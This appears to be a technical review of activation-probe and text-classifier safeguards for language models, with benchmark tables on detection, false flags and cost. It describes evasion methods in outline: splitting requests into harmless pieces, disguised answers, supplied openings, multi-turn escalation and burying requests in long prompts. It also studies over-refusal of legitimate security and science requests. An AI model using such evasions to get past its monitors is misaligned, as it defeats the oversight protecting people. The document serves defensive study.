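Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found small gains of this kind even without averaging the scores. They sent the escalated prompts to a classifier as large as the protected model. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained last layer as the first stage cut computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. But if the first threshold was too high, the cascade could do worse than the probe alone, because it treated everything below the threshold as harmless.

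The researchers warn that these gains may disappear against attackers. An attacker who finds a reliable way to keep the probe's score low doesn't have to fool the stronger classifier. The average escalation rate doesn't protect against this, because the attacker can choose prompts unlike the ones used to measure it.

Operators would also struggle to find such misses by sampling ordinary traffic. If a probe escalates 5.5% of the million exchanges in the earlier example and misses five of the 100 harmful ones, those five are among the about 945,000 exchanges it did not escalate. A random sample of 10,000 of these would most likely contain none of the five. The operator therefore needs to test the first stage with deliberate attacks, even if the second has already done well on its own.

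Giving the first stage a broader target can make it harder to evade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an OpenAI system from the GPT-5 generation in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology before a more expensive classifier looks for harm. An attacker has to disguise the topic as well as the harmful purpose. However, the expensive classifier also has to review students' questions about cells, which raises the operator's costs. Anthropic's first stage, a probe, looks for jailbreak attempts instead. This sends fewer ordinary biology questions to the external classifier but relies more on the probe's accuracy.

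### What developers have deployed

Anthropic has kept using the combination since the Sonnet 4.5 test. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a two-stage safeguard against cyber misuse. A probe screens activations across all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, down from 42%. Much of this drop may be due to more permissive rules rather than the architecture. The safeguard's rules allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs.

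Anthropic's descriptions of the safeguards for some other Claude models don't specify whether the classifiers use activations, and this can't be inferred from how the safeguards affect users. The system card *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that when cyber classifiers detect a relevant request, the older Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards for high-risk uses of biology and cybersecurity.

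Kramár and colleagues say their research informed Google's use of probes in Gemini, but they present the cascade with Flash as an experiment. Their paper doesn't show that the live service sends uncertain prompts to Flash.

OpenAI added internal classifiers for GPT-5.6 to safeguards that already included external classifiers. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published the weights it uses to combine the two scores and the share of traffic that reaches the second stage.

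## What each kind of classifier catches and misses

The external classifier in a cascade can't correct a miss by the probe in front of it, so an operator needs to know which kinds of harm each classifier tends to miss. This depends largely on where the evidence appears, which may be in the prompt, the answer, the relation between the two, or an earlier turn. A classifier can't detect the harm if it receives neither the relevant text nor activations computed from it.

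### Openly harmful requests

A plain request for help with an attack is the easiest case, because the prompt contains everything a classifier needs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a single direction in the activations separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each kind are enough to find it. Researchers had disabled refusals in some of the models, so the signal doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

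Text classifiers also do well here on average. In Google's tests on short cyberattack prompts, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6%. However, *Harmful Intent* describes a deployed nine-billion-parameter classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Text monitors have a small advantage over probes on isolated requests about cyberattacks at low false-positive rates. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe and three text monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. At the looser of two thresholds, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. The text monitors caught 74.8% to 76.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.3% to 3.3% of the harmless ones. Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that the lower false-positive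 rate matters more than the few extra detections.

The same probe had been trained on long agent sessions, where it easily beat a text monitor. Single messages were less like its training data, whereas the text monitors were general-purpose models with no special training for either task.

### Requests and answers that look harmless separately

Anthropic's original system scored the prompt and the answer separately, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation through either one.

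In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks up a harmful request and spreads the pieces through a longer, harmless text. The prompt classifier receives every piece, but no passage looks like a harmful request until the protected model puts the pieces together to answer.

In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example with metaphors or innocent names for dangerous substances. The answer classifier receives text that appears to be about something else. It can recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, without the prompt, but others make sense only to a reader who knows what the user asked for. An attacker can also combine the two methods, so that each classifier receives something that looks harmless.

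These tricks also make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried two attacks of this sort on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The first attack left the model with a good deal of its ability, and the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that preserved more.

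Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time with the whole conversation as context. A reconstruction attack often becomes detectable when the model starts to reassemble the pieces in its answer. Disguised language is also easier to recognise next to the prompt that set up the disguise.

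Anthropic's existing prompt classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, worked well without a new training method when the researchers gave it the answer as well as the prompt. This change raised the cost of the safeguards by about 50%, because the old answer classifier had been a smaller model.

After the system began judging prompt and answer together, testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. That supports the change, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement the change caused. The new system also used a larger model to check answers, and it protected Claude Opus 4 rather than Claude Sonnet 3.7, though the researchers doubted that the difference in protected models mattered much. They didn't test a Haiku-sized classifier that received only the answer, which would have separated the effect of context from the effect of size.

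An internal classifier that scores the answer takes the prompt into account automatically, because the activations at each answer token depend on the prompt. To write a useful answer in disguised language, the model presumably also has to represent what the disguised words stand for. Reconstruction attacks are harder to detect with a probe that scores only the prompt, because the model may not have combined the pieces by that point.

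There is some direct evidence that activations reveal disguised meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned to communicate in a cipher. Probes trained on the original models still worked on the altered ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.989. A text classifier that didn't know the cipher would receive only scrambled characters. Youstra and colleagues, whose earlier work Kramár and colleagues cite, also found that probes defend against ciphers better than language models do.

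### Very long prompts

A harmful request can also be stated plainly but surrounded by so much other text that a classifier misses it. Google's researchers tested this by placing short harmful requests among code from public repositories, either at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They also wrote multi-turn conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become openly malicious. The table shows how the classifiers did on each type of prompt and how often they flagged harmless prompts of similar form.

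| Test | Simple mean probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

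The percentages for long-context attacks are consistent with a test of 231 prompts. On that count, the simple mean probe caught two, the selected probe caught 224 and Flash caught 217. The selected probe and Flash both handled long contexts well, and they differed by only seven prompts.

A more elaborate probe can still fail on long prompts. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks. The moving-average probe missed fewer than 2%, but it also flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe had low rates of both errors.

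Text classifiers can fail in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55% of the long attacks but only 11% of the short ones. An operator who uses a small external classifier to save money therefore needs to test it on long prompts as carefully as they would test a probe.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, no probe had a lower weighted error than Flash or Pro, although they write that one probe outperformed all the language models they tested. That probe's error was 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. Most probes did beat Flash-Lite overall, and several beat all three language models on long-context attacks.

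### Harm that builds over several turns

Spreading a harmful aim over a conversation can weaken a model's trained refusals. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), three models received the same harmful objectives either in one message or through a conversation with a simulated user. The models, including some that had seemed robust to the single message, were much more compliant in the conversations. A classifier that receives only the latest message may also be unable to tell that it is harmful, because "And how much would I need?" could follow a question about cake or about poison.

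The remedy is to give the classifier the whole conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) measured how much the earlier turns contribute by running three automated attack tools against three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Their harm score, like the Internal Compliance Score, uses the direction between two average activations, in this case one for harmful conversations and one for harmless conversations on matching topics.

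Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on. The scores separated them best when the model had the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns generally made the separation worse, and so did pasting the conversation into a single message, so both the content of the earlier turns and the division into turns seem to contribute. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement over time may come from later messages being more explicit.

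The directions also differed between attack tools. A direction that worked well on conversations from one tool often did worse on those from another, so a probe trained on one style of escalation may miss another style. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that these differences could explain why probes trained on single messages get worse in conversations. They didn't test a probe as a working safeguard, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

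Google's results are consistent with this. Its selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks (68 of 259) even though its training data included such attacks, while Flash missed 14% (35). But Flash also flagged more of the harmless conversations, 12 of 61 compared with the probe's seven. Some of its advantage may therefore come from flagging more readily, and Google doesn't report the two classifiers at the same false-positive rate. The tradeoff was more extreme for the moving-average probe, which missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations.

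Alfano and colleagues tested probes and text monitors on agent sessions. All became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, but the researchers' own probe was the most accurate at every length. Only 29 of the sessions reached 128,000 preceding tokens. Longer sessions also differed in content, so the decline isn't necessarily due to length alone.

One of their examples shows how context can hide harm from a text monitor. A user presents destroying a company's billing records as a routine step in shutting down an old system. The user first asks the agent only to check what is there, then in a later message asks it to make the data unrecoverable, and the agent starts to comply. The probe flagged the second request and the agent's action. A text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model, flagged neither, although it had the preceding conversation. The researchers selected this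 single example, but it agrees with their overall finding that the probe was better at locating harm within a session.

### Harmless questions with harmful answers

A user can ask which cleaners are dangerous together and receive instructions for making a toxic gas. The model may have misinterpreted the request, or something else in its input may have caused the harmful answer. A prompt classifier can't detect this, whether it uses text or activations. Google's published tests cover only probes that classify prompts, so they don't measure how well probes catch harmful answers to innocent prompts.

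Any classifier that scores the answer can detect the problem if the answer is recognisably harmful. Recognising a harmful answer seems to be somewhat harder than recognising a harmful request. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance from the model, although the gap was smaller at the looser threshold. An operator who tests a classifier only on prompts may therefore overestimate how well it will do on answers.

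Attackers sometimes supply the opening words of a harmful answer so that the model appears to have agreed already. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compares five defenses against this and four other attacks. It also proposes response-time probing, in which a linear probe scores the activations of the first few tokens the model generates after the supplied opening. In the June 2026 results, none of 40 supplied-opening attacks succeeded on any of seven models when the probe could halt the answer. Llama Guard 3 was given the prompts and answers for 80 attacked responses from each of two models, and flagged none.

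In a note added in November 2026, Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. If correct, those results would be strong evidence against external output classifiers. The original figures remain in the text, so readers could easily cite them by mistake.

The result for Llama Guard 3 was doubtful even before the correction. Mitra wrote that 70% to 100% of the attacked responses contained harmful content, but in the paper's main results, one of the two attacks succeeded only 3% of the time against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. If so, nearly all the responses to that attack were safe, and Llama Guard 3 was right not to flag them. The classifier also does much better in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, with an average F1 of 0.770 on answers from eight benchmarks.

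Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the faulty code. The argument is that if a defence intervenes only when the activations at one layer look different from harmless ones, it will miss any attack that makes them look harmless. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how easy such an attack would be. It is still a reason for operators to score the answer as well as the prompt, and to avoid relying on one layer.

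### Harmful questions with safe answers

When a user asks how to make a toxic gas and the model declines, a prompt classifier will still flag the request. Whether this is an error depends on what the operator wants to know. The flag helps identify users who repeatedly ask for dangerous things. But if the wrapper stops the exchange, it may block a safe and helpful reply, such as advice on airing out a room after an accident. An answer or exchange classifier can let that reply through if it responds to the answer and not just to the alarming question.

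Ant Group's test set for streaming classifiers, SingStreamBench, measures whether a classifier stays silent while an answer is safe and reacts when harm begins. The examples start from questions and answers in existing safety datasets. Three language models had to agree on whether each original answer was harmful before Ant Group used it. Besides the unchanged originals, the benchmark includes:

- harmful questions that the model safely refuses
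- safe openings followed by a safe continuation
- safe background or disclaimers followed by a harmful answer
- harmful questions with background text placed before them
- several harmless questions combined with a harmful one, where safe material comes before the harmful part of the answer

To find where the harm starts in each answer, a language model judged the first sentence, then the first two, and so on until the text became unsafe. This avoids having to decide whether a single word such as "mix" is harmful. The core set has 210 hand-checked examples, and a larger version has 2,428.

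The table gives AUROCs on the core set for individual tokens and for complete answers, which are ranked by their highest token score. The four internal classifiers differ only in training method. Ant Group used its own versions of the Anthropic and Kelp methods.

| Classifier | Complete answers | Individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SingProbe (internal) | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Anthropic's training method (internal) | 0.988 | 0.953 |
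| Kelp's training method (internal) | 0.994 | 0.909 |
| Equal weight for every token (internal) | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict mode (external) | 0.967 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict mode (external) | 0.962 | 0.868 |

Kelp's method was the best at deciding whether an answer contained any harm, but the worst of the internal methods at finding where in the answer the harm was. An operator who only reviews finished answers would hardly notice this weakness, but one who stops answers while users are reading them would block more safe text or let more harmful text through.

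On the larger version, Anthropic's method scored 0.934 at locating harm and SingProbe scored 0.929, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The better external classifier scored 0.853. On FineHarm, an earlier dataset of answers with token-level labels, SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B both scored 0.955. The internal classifiers' lead therefore appears mainly on examples Ant Group designed to separate a harmful question from a harmful answer.

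Some of that lead probably comes from training data. Ant Group trained its probes on harmful questions paired with both harmful answers and safe refusals, which is good preparation for this benchmark. An external classifier trained on the same pairs might close part of the gap, but Ant Group didn't test one. Even the simplest probe, the one with equal weights, beat both external classifiers at locating harm.

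AUROC doesn't show how many harmful tokens a user would receive before the score passed a given threshold, or how many safe refusals a wrapper would interrupt at that threshold.

Alfano and colleagues addressed the same problem through their labels. They divided each agent session into separate requests, actions and explanations, and labelled each one, so a refusal after a harmful request counted as harmless. In three matched comparisons, probes trained on these labels located harm better than probes trained on one label for the whole session. The session-label probes were better at detecting whether a session contained any harm. Detailed labels therefore better suit an operator who wants to stop an answer at the right moment, while session labels may suit one who wants to find sessions for later review.

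### Harm outside the conversation

Someone can ask for different parts of a dangerous procedure in separate conversations, or from separate accounts, so that no single conversation reveals the purpose. None of the classifiers described here would connect those requests. Anthropic's exchange classifier and probe score each exchange using only the conversation it belongs to as context. Reading the protected model's activations doesn't help, because the model computes them from that same conversation.

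To detect such a pattern, an operator has to compare records across conversations and work out which accounts belong to the same person. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level strategies as a complement to probes, but don't test any. Scores too weak to justify a refusal could still be useful in such strategies if the same user produced many of them.

Ordinary answers can also be used to do harm later. A fraudster might ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice and send it to people who owe nothing. The request and the answer are the same as a real shopkeeper's, so a classifier can't detect the fraud from either text or from the activations. Blocking such requests would also block the shopkeeper's.

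The table summarizes these cases. Where no test exists, the entry is inferred from what the classifier receives. The prompt column applies to a classifier that receives the whole conversation so far, and the last column applies to a probe that scores both the prompt and the answer.

| Kind of harm | Prompt text only | Answer text only | Prompt and answer text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
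| Openly harmful prompt | Detects | Only if the answer is harmful | Detects | Detects |
| Request spread over innocuous pieces | Often misses | Detects if the answer isn't disguised | Often detects once the answer begins | Probably detects once the answer begins |
| Answer that looks harmless without its prompt | Only if the prompt reveals the aim | Misses | Often detects | Probably detects |
| Harm that emerges over several turns | Detects many | Only if the latest answer is harmful | Should detect more | Detects many, varies with training |
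| Short harmful passage in a very long prompt | Depends on the model | Only if the answer is harmful | Depends on the model | Depends on how the probe combines scores |
| Innocent prompt, harmful answer | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Harmful prompt, safely declined | Flags the prompt | Stays silent | Can flag the prompt and pass the answer | Can flag the prompt and pass the answer |
| Harm divided among conversations or accounts | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
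| Ordinary answer later misused | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

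## Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic

Suppose an authorised investigator pastes in a malicious program from a company's server and asks how it spreads, while another user pastes in the same program and asks how to adapt it to attack a different company. The requests share the code and most of the technical vocabulary, but the operator wants to answer the first and refuse the second. A classifier that detects harmful intent would give them clearly different scores, but one that detects a dangerous topic would score both highly, and the moderation system would block the investigator as well as the attacker.

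Many tests of probes can't show whether a probe detects harm or only the topic. If the harmful examples are about malware and the harmless ones are about recipes, a probe can get a nearly perfect score by detecting the topic alone.

### A test on matched pairs

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic. The main probe, a very simple one, takes the highest value of each number in one layer's activation vector across the request's tokens. It then measures how far the resulting vector lies along the direction from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. The Internal Compliance Score also uses a direction between two averages.

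Schwarz fitted this direction for each of five open models, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Schwarz used another 200 requests to choose the layer and set a threshold that about 95% of harmful requests would exceed. The resulting probes were then tested on 320 new AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. They separated the two groups almost perfectly, and none flagged more than three of the XSTest prompts.

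Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to 450 matched pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar wording. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The table shows the results for the main group of 70 pairs.

| Protected model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
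|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% |

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B let through only one of the 70 legitimate requests. In the other three groups of pairs, AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344, and the thresholds caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests while blocking 47% to 100% of legitimate ones.

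### Correct rankings without a usable threshold

Most of the harmful requests scored higher than the legitimate requests they were paired with, so the probes responded to something besides the topic. That isn't enough to moderate a chatbot, because the wrapper compares every request with the same threshold and never receives the paired request. These made-up scores show the problem.

| Topic | Legitimate request | Harmful request |
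|---|---|---|
| Malware | 8 | 9 |
| Phishing | 6 | 7 |
| Stolen passwords | 4 | 5 |
| Fake reviews | 2 | 3 |

The harmful request scores higher in all four pairs. But a threshold of 2.5, which catches every harmful request, also blocks three of the four legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 blocks no legitimate requests but catches only the malware attack. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate is 37.5% at both thresholds, and no other threshold gives a lower average. Across all 16 pairings of a harmful request with a legitimate one, the harmful request scores higher in 10, for an AUROC of 0.625. Changing the topic moves the score by at least two points, while changing the intent moves it by only one.

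Choosing a new threshold therefore removes only some of the errors. Schwarz set thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, without refitting the probes. The average of the two error rates, which would be 50% for guessing, fell from 49% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37% to 23% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Schwarz calls this pattern an "entanglement wall" and set criteria for it in advance. A probe had to do very well on the broad test, lose more than 0.10 of AUROC on the matched pairs, still rank those pairs better than chance, and have an average error above 20% even after the threshold was reset. It also had to show a clear problem with missed attacks or false flags at the original threshold, and the confidence intervals had to support each condition. Three of the five probes met all the criteria. The evidence for the two on Qwen models was mixed, mainly because their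 average error after resetting could plausibly be below 20%.

Schwarz also trained three standard classifiers on the same activations: logistic regression, a support-vector machine and a small neural network. At their original thresholds, they blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked requests better than the simple probe did, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. It had a different balance of errors, but still no threshold from the broad data worked well on both kinds of request.

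### How much the training data explains

A developer of production probes could fairly object that 200 training requests are very few. The probe also didn't have to learn to tell an attacker from an investigator during training, because nearly any feature that distinguishes AdvBench from everyday instructions would have worked. Other developers had altered two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to refuse less, but this doesn't explain the result, because two of the three unaltered models also met all the criteria.

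The text-only baselines also suggest that the problem comes from the training data. Schwarz trained one classifier on words and another on short strings of letters, using the same 200 requests. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, close to guessing. Reading text instead of activations therefore doesn't remove the problem, and the activation probes' AUROCs fell less.

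Probes trained on larger and more varied data did much better. In a further test on three of the models, Schwarz fitted two other probes on 3,008 requests in 43 categories, 24 harmful and 19 harmless. These probes also accounted for how the numbers in the activation vector vary together, giving less weight to directions in which all requests differ widely. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, they caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main group and blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. In the other groups, they caught 56% to 91% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of the legitimate ones. These figures may be optimistic, because Schwarz picked the two methods after they had ranked the matched pairs well. Schwarz also changed the training data, the layers and the way of combining tokens at the same time, so the test doesn't show which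 helped most.

Training directly on matched pairs restored most of the ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. On the same three models, ordinary classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained on the main group still scored 0.930 to 0.982 on the two largest other groups. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate these requests, but the original probes had not learned to use it.

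Part of this recovery may come from the way the pairs were written. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 when Schwarz trained it on matched pairs, so the harmful and legitimate requests must differ in vocabulary. Some of those differences probably reflect intent, such as "deploy" instead of "analyse". Others may be word choices typical of the language models that drafted the requests, and wouldn't help classify requests from real users.

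### Could a larger text classifier do better?

Schwarz didn't test a guard model on the pairs, but a check of the labels gives some idea of how well a capable external classifier could do. GPT-5.6 Sol received each of the 900 requests separately, with a written rubric, and judged whether it was harmful. It agreed with Schwarz on 97% of the harmful requests and 91% of the legitimate ones. In most of the remaining cases it was uncertain or gave no answer, and it contradicted Schwarz on only about 18 requests. The simple probes did far worse at their original thresholds. But GPT-5.6 Sol is much larger and newer than any of the five models, and running it on every request would be expensive.

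Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the protected models, could also tell the requests apart when asked. Schwarz showed it both requests from each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly for 144 pairs whichever request came first, while the probe on its activations ranked 132 correctly. The simple probe therefore captured only part of what the model could work out about the requests. The result doesn't show that the model would make a good moderator, because comparing two requests is easier than judging one alone.

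The pairs are artificial and meant to be hard, so they don't show how often a probe would block legitimate users in ordinary traffic, where requests like these are a small minority. One person assigned all the labels, but dropping the pairs where GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement contradicted the label changed AUROC by no more than 0.023. The matching is a bigger concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol rated the wording of the two requests as similar in only 72% of its judgements.

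### Probes trained on legitimate security work

Google's probes show that better training data can help. Kramár and colleagues trained them on hard negatives that included questions about past incidents (such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach), requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security courses. The table shows the results on new hard negatives.

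| Classifier | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|
| Selected probe | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.5% |
| Simple mean probe | 11.4% |

The selected probe flagged fewer than half as many legitimate requests as Flash, and both missed the same share of short attacks. Pro flagged as few legitimate requests as the probe but missed nearly twice as many attacks. The percentages are consistent with a test of 149 legitimate requests, of which the probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21. These counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Google had trained the probe for this task, whereas Flash was only given written instructions.

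Google's result is strong evidence that a probe doesn't have to flag everything about cybersecurity. But it doesn't contradict Schwarz's result, because Google's hard negatives were not written to match particular attacks. A question about a famous breach is probably easier to recognise as legitimate than a request to analyse live malware.

Alfano and colleagues built the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests into their labels. They always count developing a patch as harmless and stealing credentials as harmful, but they count network scanning and penetration testing as harmful only when the purpose is offensive. A language model applied these rules to more than a million passages from agent sessions, answering a series of questions about each one. The probe was still improving as the number of labelled passages approached a million, which suggests that more such data would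 help.

Even with this training, the probe flagged legitimate, isolated security requests more often than the text monitors did. At the stricter of its two thresholds, it flagged 2.0% of the harmless requests from CyberSecEval, while the three text monitors flagged 0.1% to 0.3%. It also caught more of the harmful ones.

The same probe rarely raised false alarms on ordinary programming work. At the looser threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or about 18, while each text monitor flagged at most three. The probe had many more chances to be wrong because it scored every token, while the text monitors scored each session as a whole or in a few large parts.

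### False flags in science

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar weakness in biology and chemistry. When they set their probe and external classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. They give no figures, so the gap could be small. It still matters to an operator because a low refusal rate across all users can hide a much higher rate among biologists. One remedy they suggest is generating training examples that precisely mark the boundary between permitted and prohibited requests.

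Adding harmless examples to the training data may not prevent false flags if the training method rewards a probe for reacting to a few alarming words. He et al., some of whom are at Anthropic, point out that Anthropic's probe produced such false flags even though its training data already contained many harmless conversations about biology. They blame training's focus on the highest-scoring tokens, since a pathogen's name can score highly in a lecture as well as in a plan for an attack.

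Their method keeps Anthropic's 16-token averages but replaces the softmax weighting with the mean of the eight highest windows, so that no single window decides the result. For harmless conversations only, a second term in the loss penalises scores that vary widely among the suspicious windows:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × variance of the suspicious windows' scores

Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, probably because real evidence of harm can appear in several separate places.

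At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method improved detection by 36% over earlier streaming probes. On one model, it roughly matched a fine-tuned language model at detecting biological threats, and did better on chemical threats but worse on a broader set of high-stakes conversations. The eight windows can overlap and cover as few as 23 tokens, so the method requires one sustained suspicious passage, not evidence from different parts of the conversation. This may be why it still falsely flags long expert discussions full of technical terms, since a paragraph of ordinary virology contains suspicious words throughout.

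### Over-refusal benchmarks

Over-refusal means blocking harmless requests that sound dangerous. *PGuard* gives the broadest comparison of internal and external classifiers on this problem, using the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, another benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The table shows how many prompts each classifier flagged and the average share of answers it flagged across the two benchmarks.

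| Classifier | XSTest prompts | OR-Bench prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (external) | 7.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| WildGuard-7B (external) | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (external) | 3.8% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B (external) | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (external) | 12.9% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B, moving average (internal) | 10.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
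| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B, recurrent (internal) | 16.0% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| SIREN on Llama 3.1 8B (internal) | 25.8% | 19.1% | 5.4% |

The moving-average version of PGuard on Qwen3-8B flagged an average of 6.1% of the prompts, fewer than either Qwen3Guard model made from the same base. The other five versions averaged between 13.6% and 16.1%, worse than every external classifier. Alibaba doesn't explain why one version did so much better. On answers, every version of PGuard flagged several times as many as four of the five external classifiers did.

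The recurrent version on Qwen3.5-9B had roughly matched the external classifiers' F1 scores on general safety benchmarks, which shows that an average score can hide false flags on sensitive topics. Good results on XSTest aren't enough either, since Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of its prompts but blocked most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. Classifying "kill" as harmless in a question about Python is a different task from recognising a legitimate request from an investigator who needs to take malware apart. An operator with many security customers should therefore test on requests like theirs, and set the threshold on separate examples from the same kind of work.

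### What the conversation can't establish

Training on matched harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic can teach a classifier to respond to the requested action as well as the topic. More context can also help, such as an earlier message describing an infected server, or an answer containing modified malware that is ready to use.

None of this helps when an investigator and an attacker send identical conversations. The wrapper has to answer both or refuse both, however accurate its classifier is, as with the invoice reminder that a fraudster and a shopkeeper might both request.

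The conversation also doesn't show whether a user is really authorised. An investigator can write "I have the company's permission", and so can an attacker. If developers train a classifier to accept such statements, attackers will learn to include them, and if they train it to ignore them, it will block more honest users. Schwarz counted authorisation only when the request mentioned it, so a classifier could score perfectly on the matched pairs by recognising the claim, even if it couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

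An operator has to get this information from outside the chat. Schwarz suggests that systems use authenticated evidence of a user's role, permissions and ownership of the target, though the study didn't test such a system. A security company could prove its identity when it opens an account, and the wrapper could then apply a higher threshold to its employees' questions about malware. Adding the user's role to the prompt would be less reliable, because simple probes have done poorly at applying written rules to individual cases. Even with verification, an attacker can steal an employee's account, and many students and independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them.

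## Results when testers try to defeat the safeguards

Some unverified users will deliberately try to get past an operator's classifiers. Results on a fixed test set are a poor guide to how often they will succeed. If a classifier misses 2% of a set of attacks, an attacker who finds one of the missed attacks can reuse it and adapt it to other questions. Even if an attacker learned nothing from failure and each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

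Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers let through 4.4% of jailbreaks in automated tests, but people testing a later version of the same two-classifier design found 13 serious vulnerabilities. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that developers who rely on synthetic benchmarks can end up tuning their safeguards to a limited set of cases. They recommend regular red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard and report what works.

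### How Anthropic scored attacks

Anthropic gave its testers access to a guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same questions. A language model turned those answers into a list of key points for each question, and further model calls counted how many of the points each tester's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the answer from the model without safeguards.

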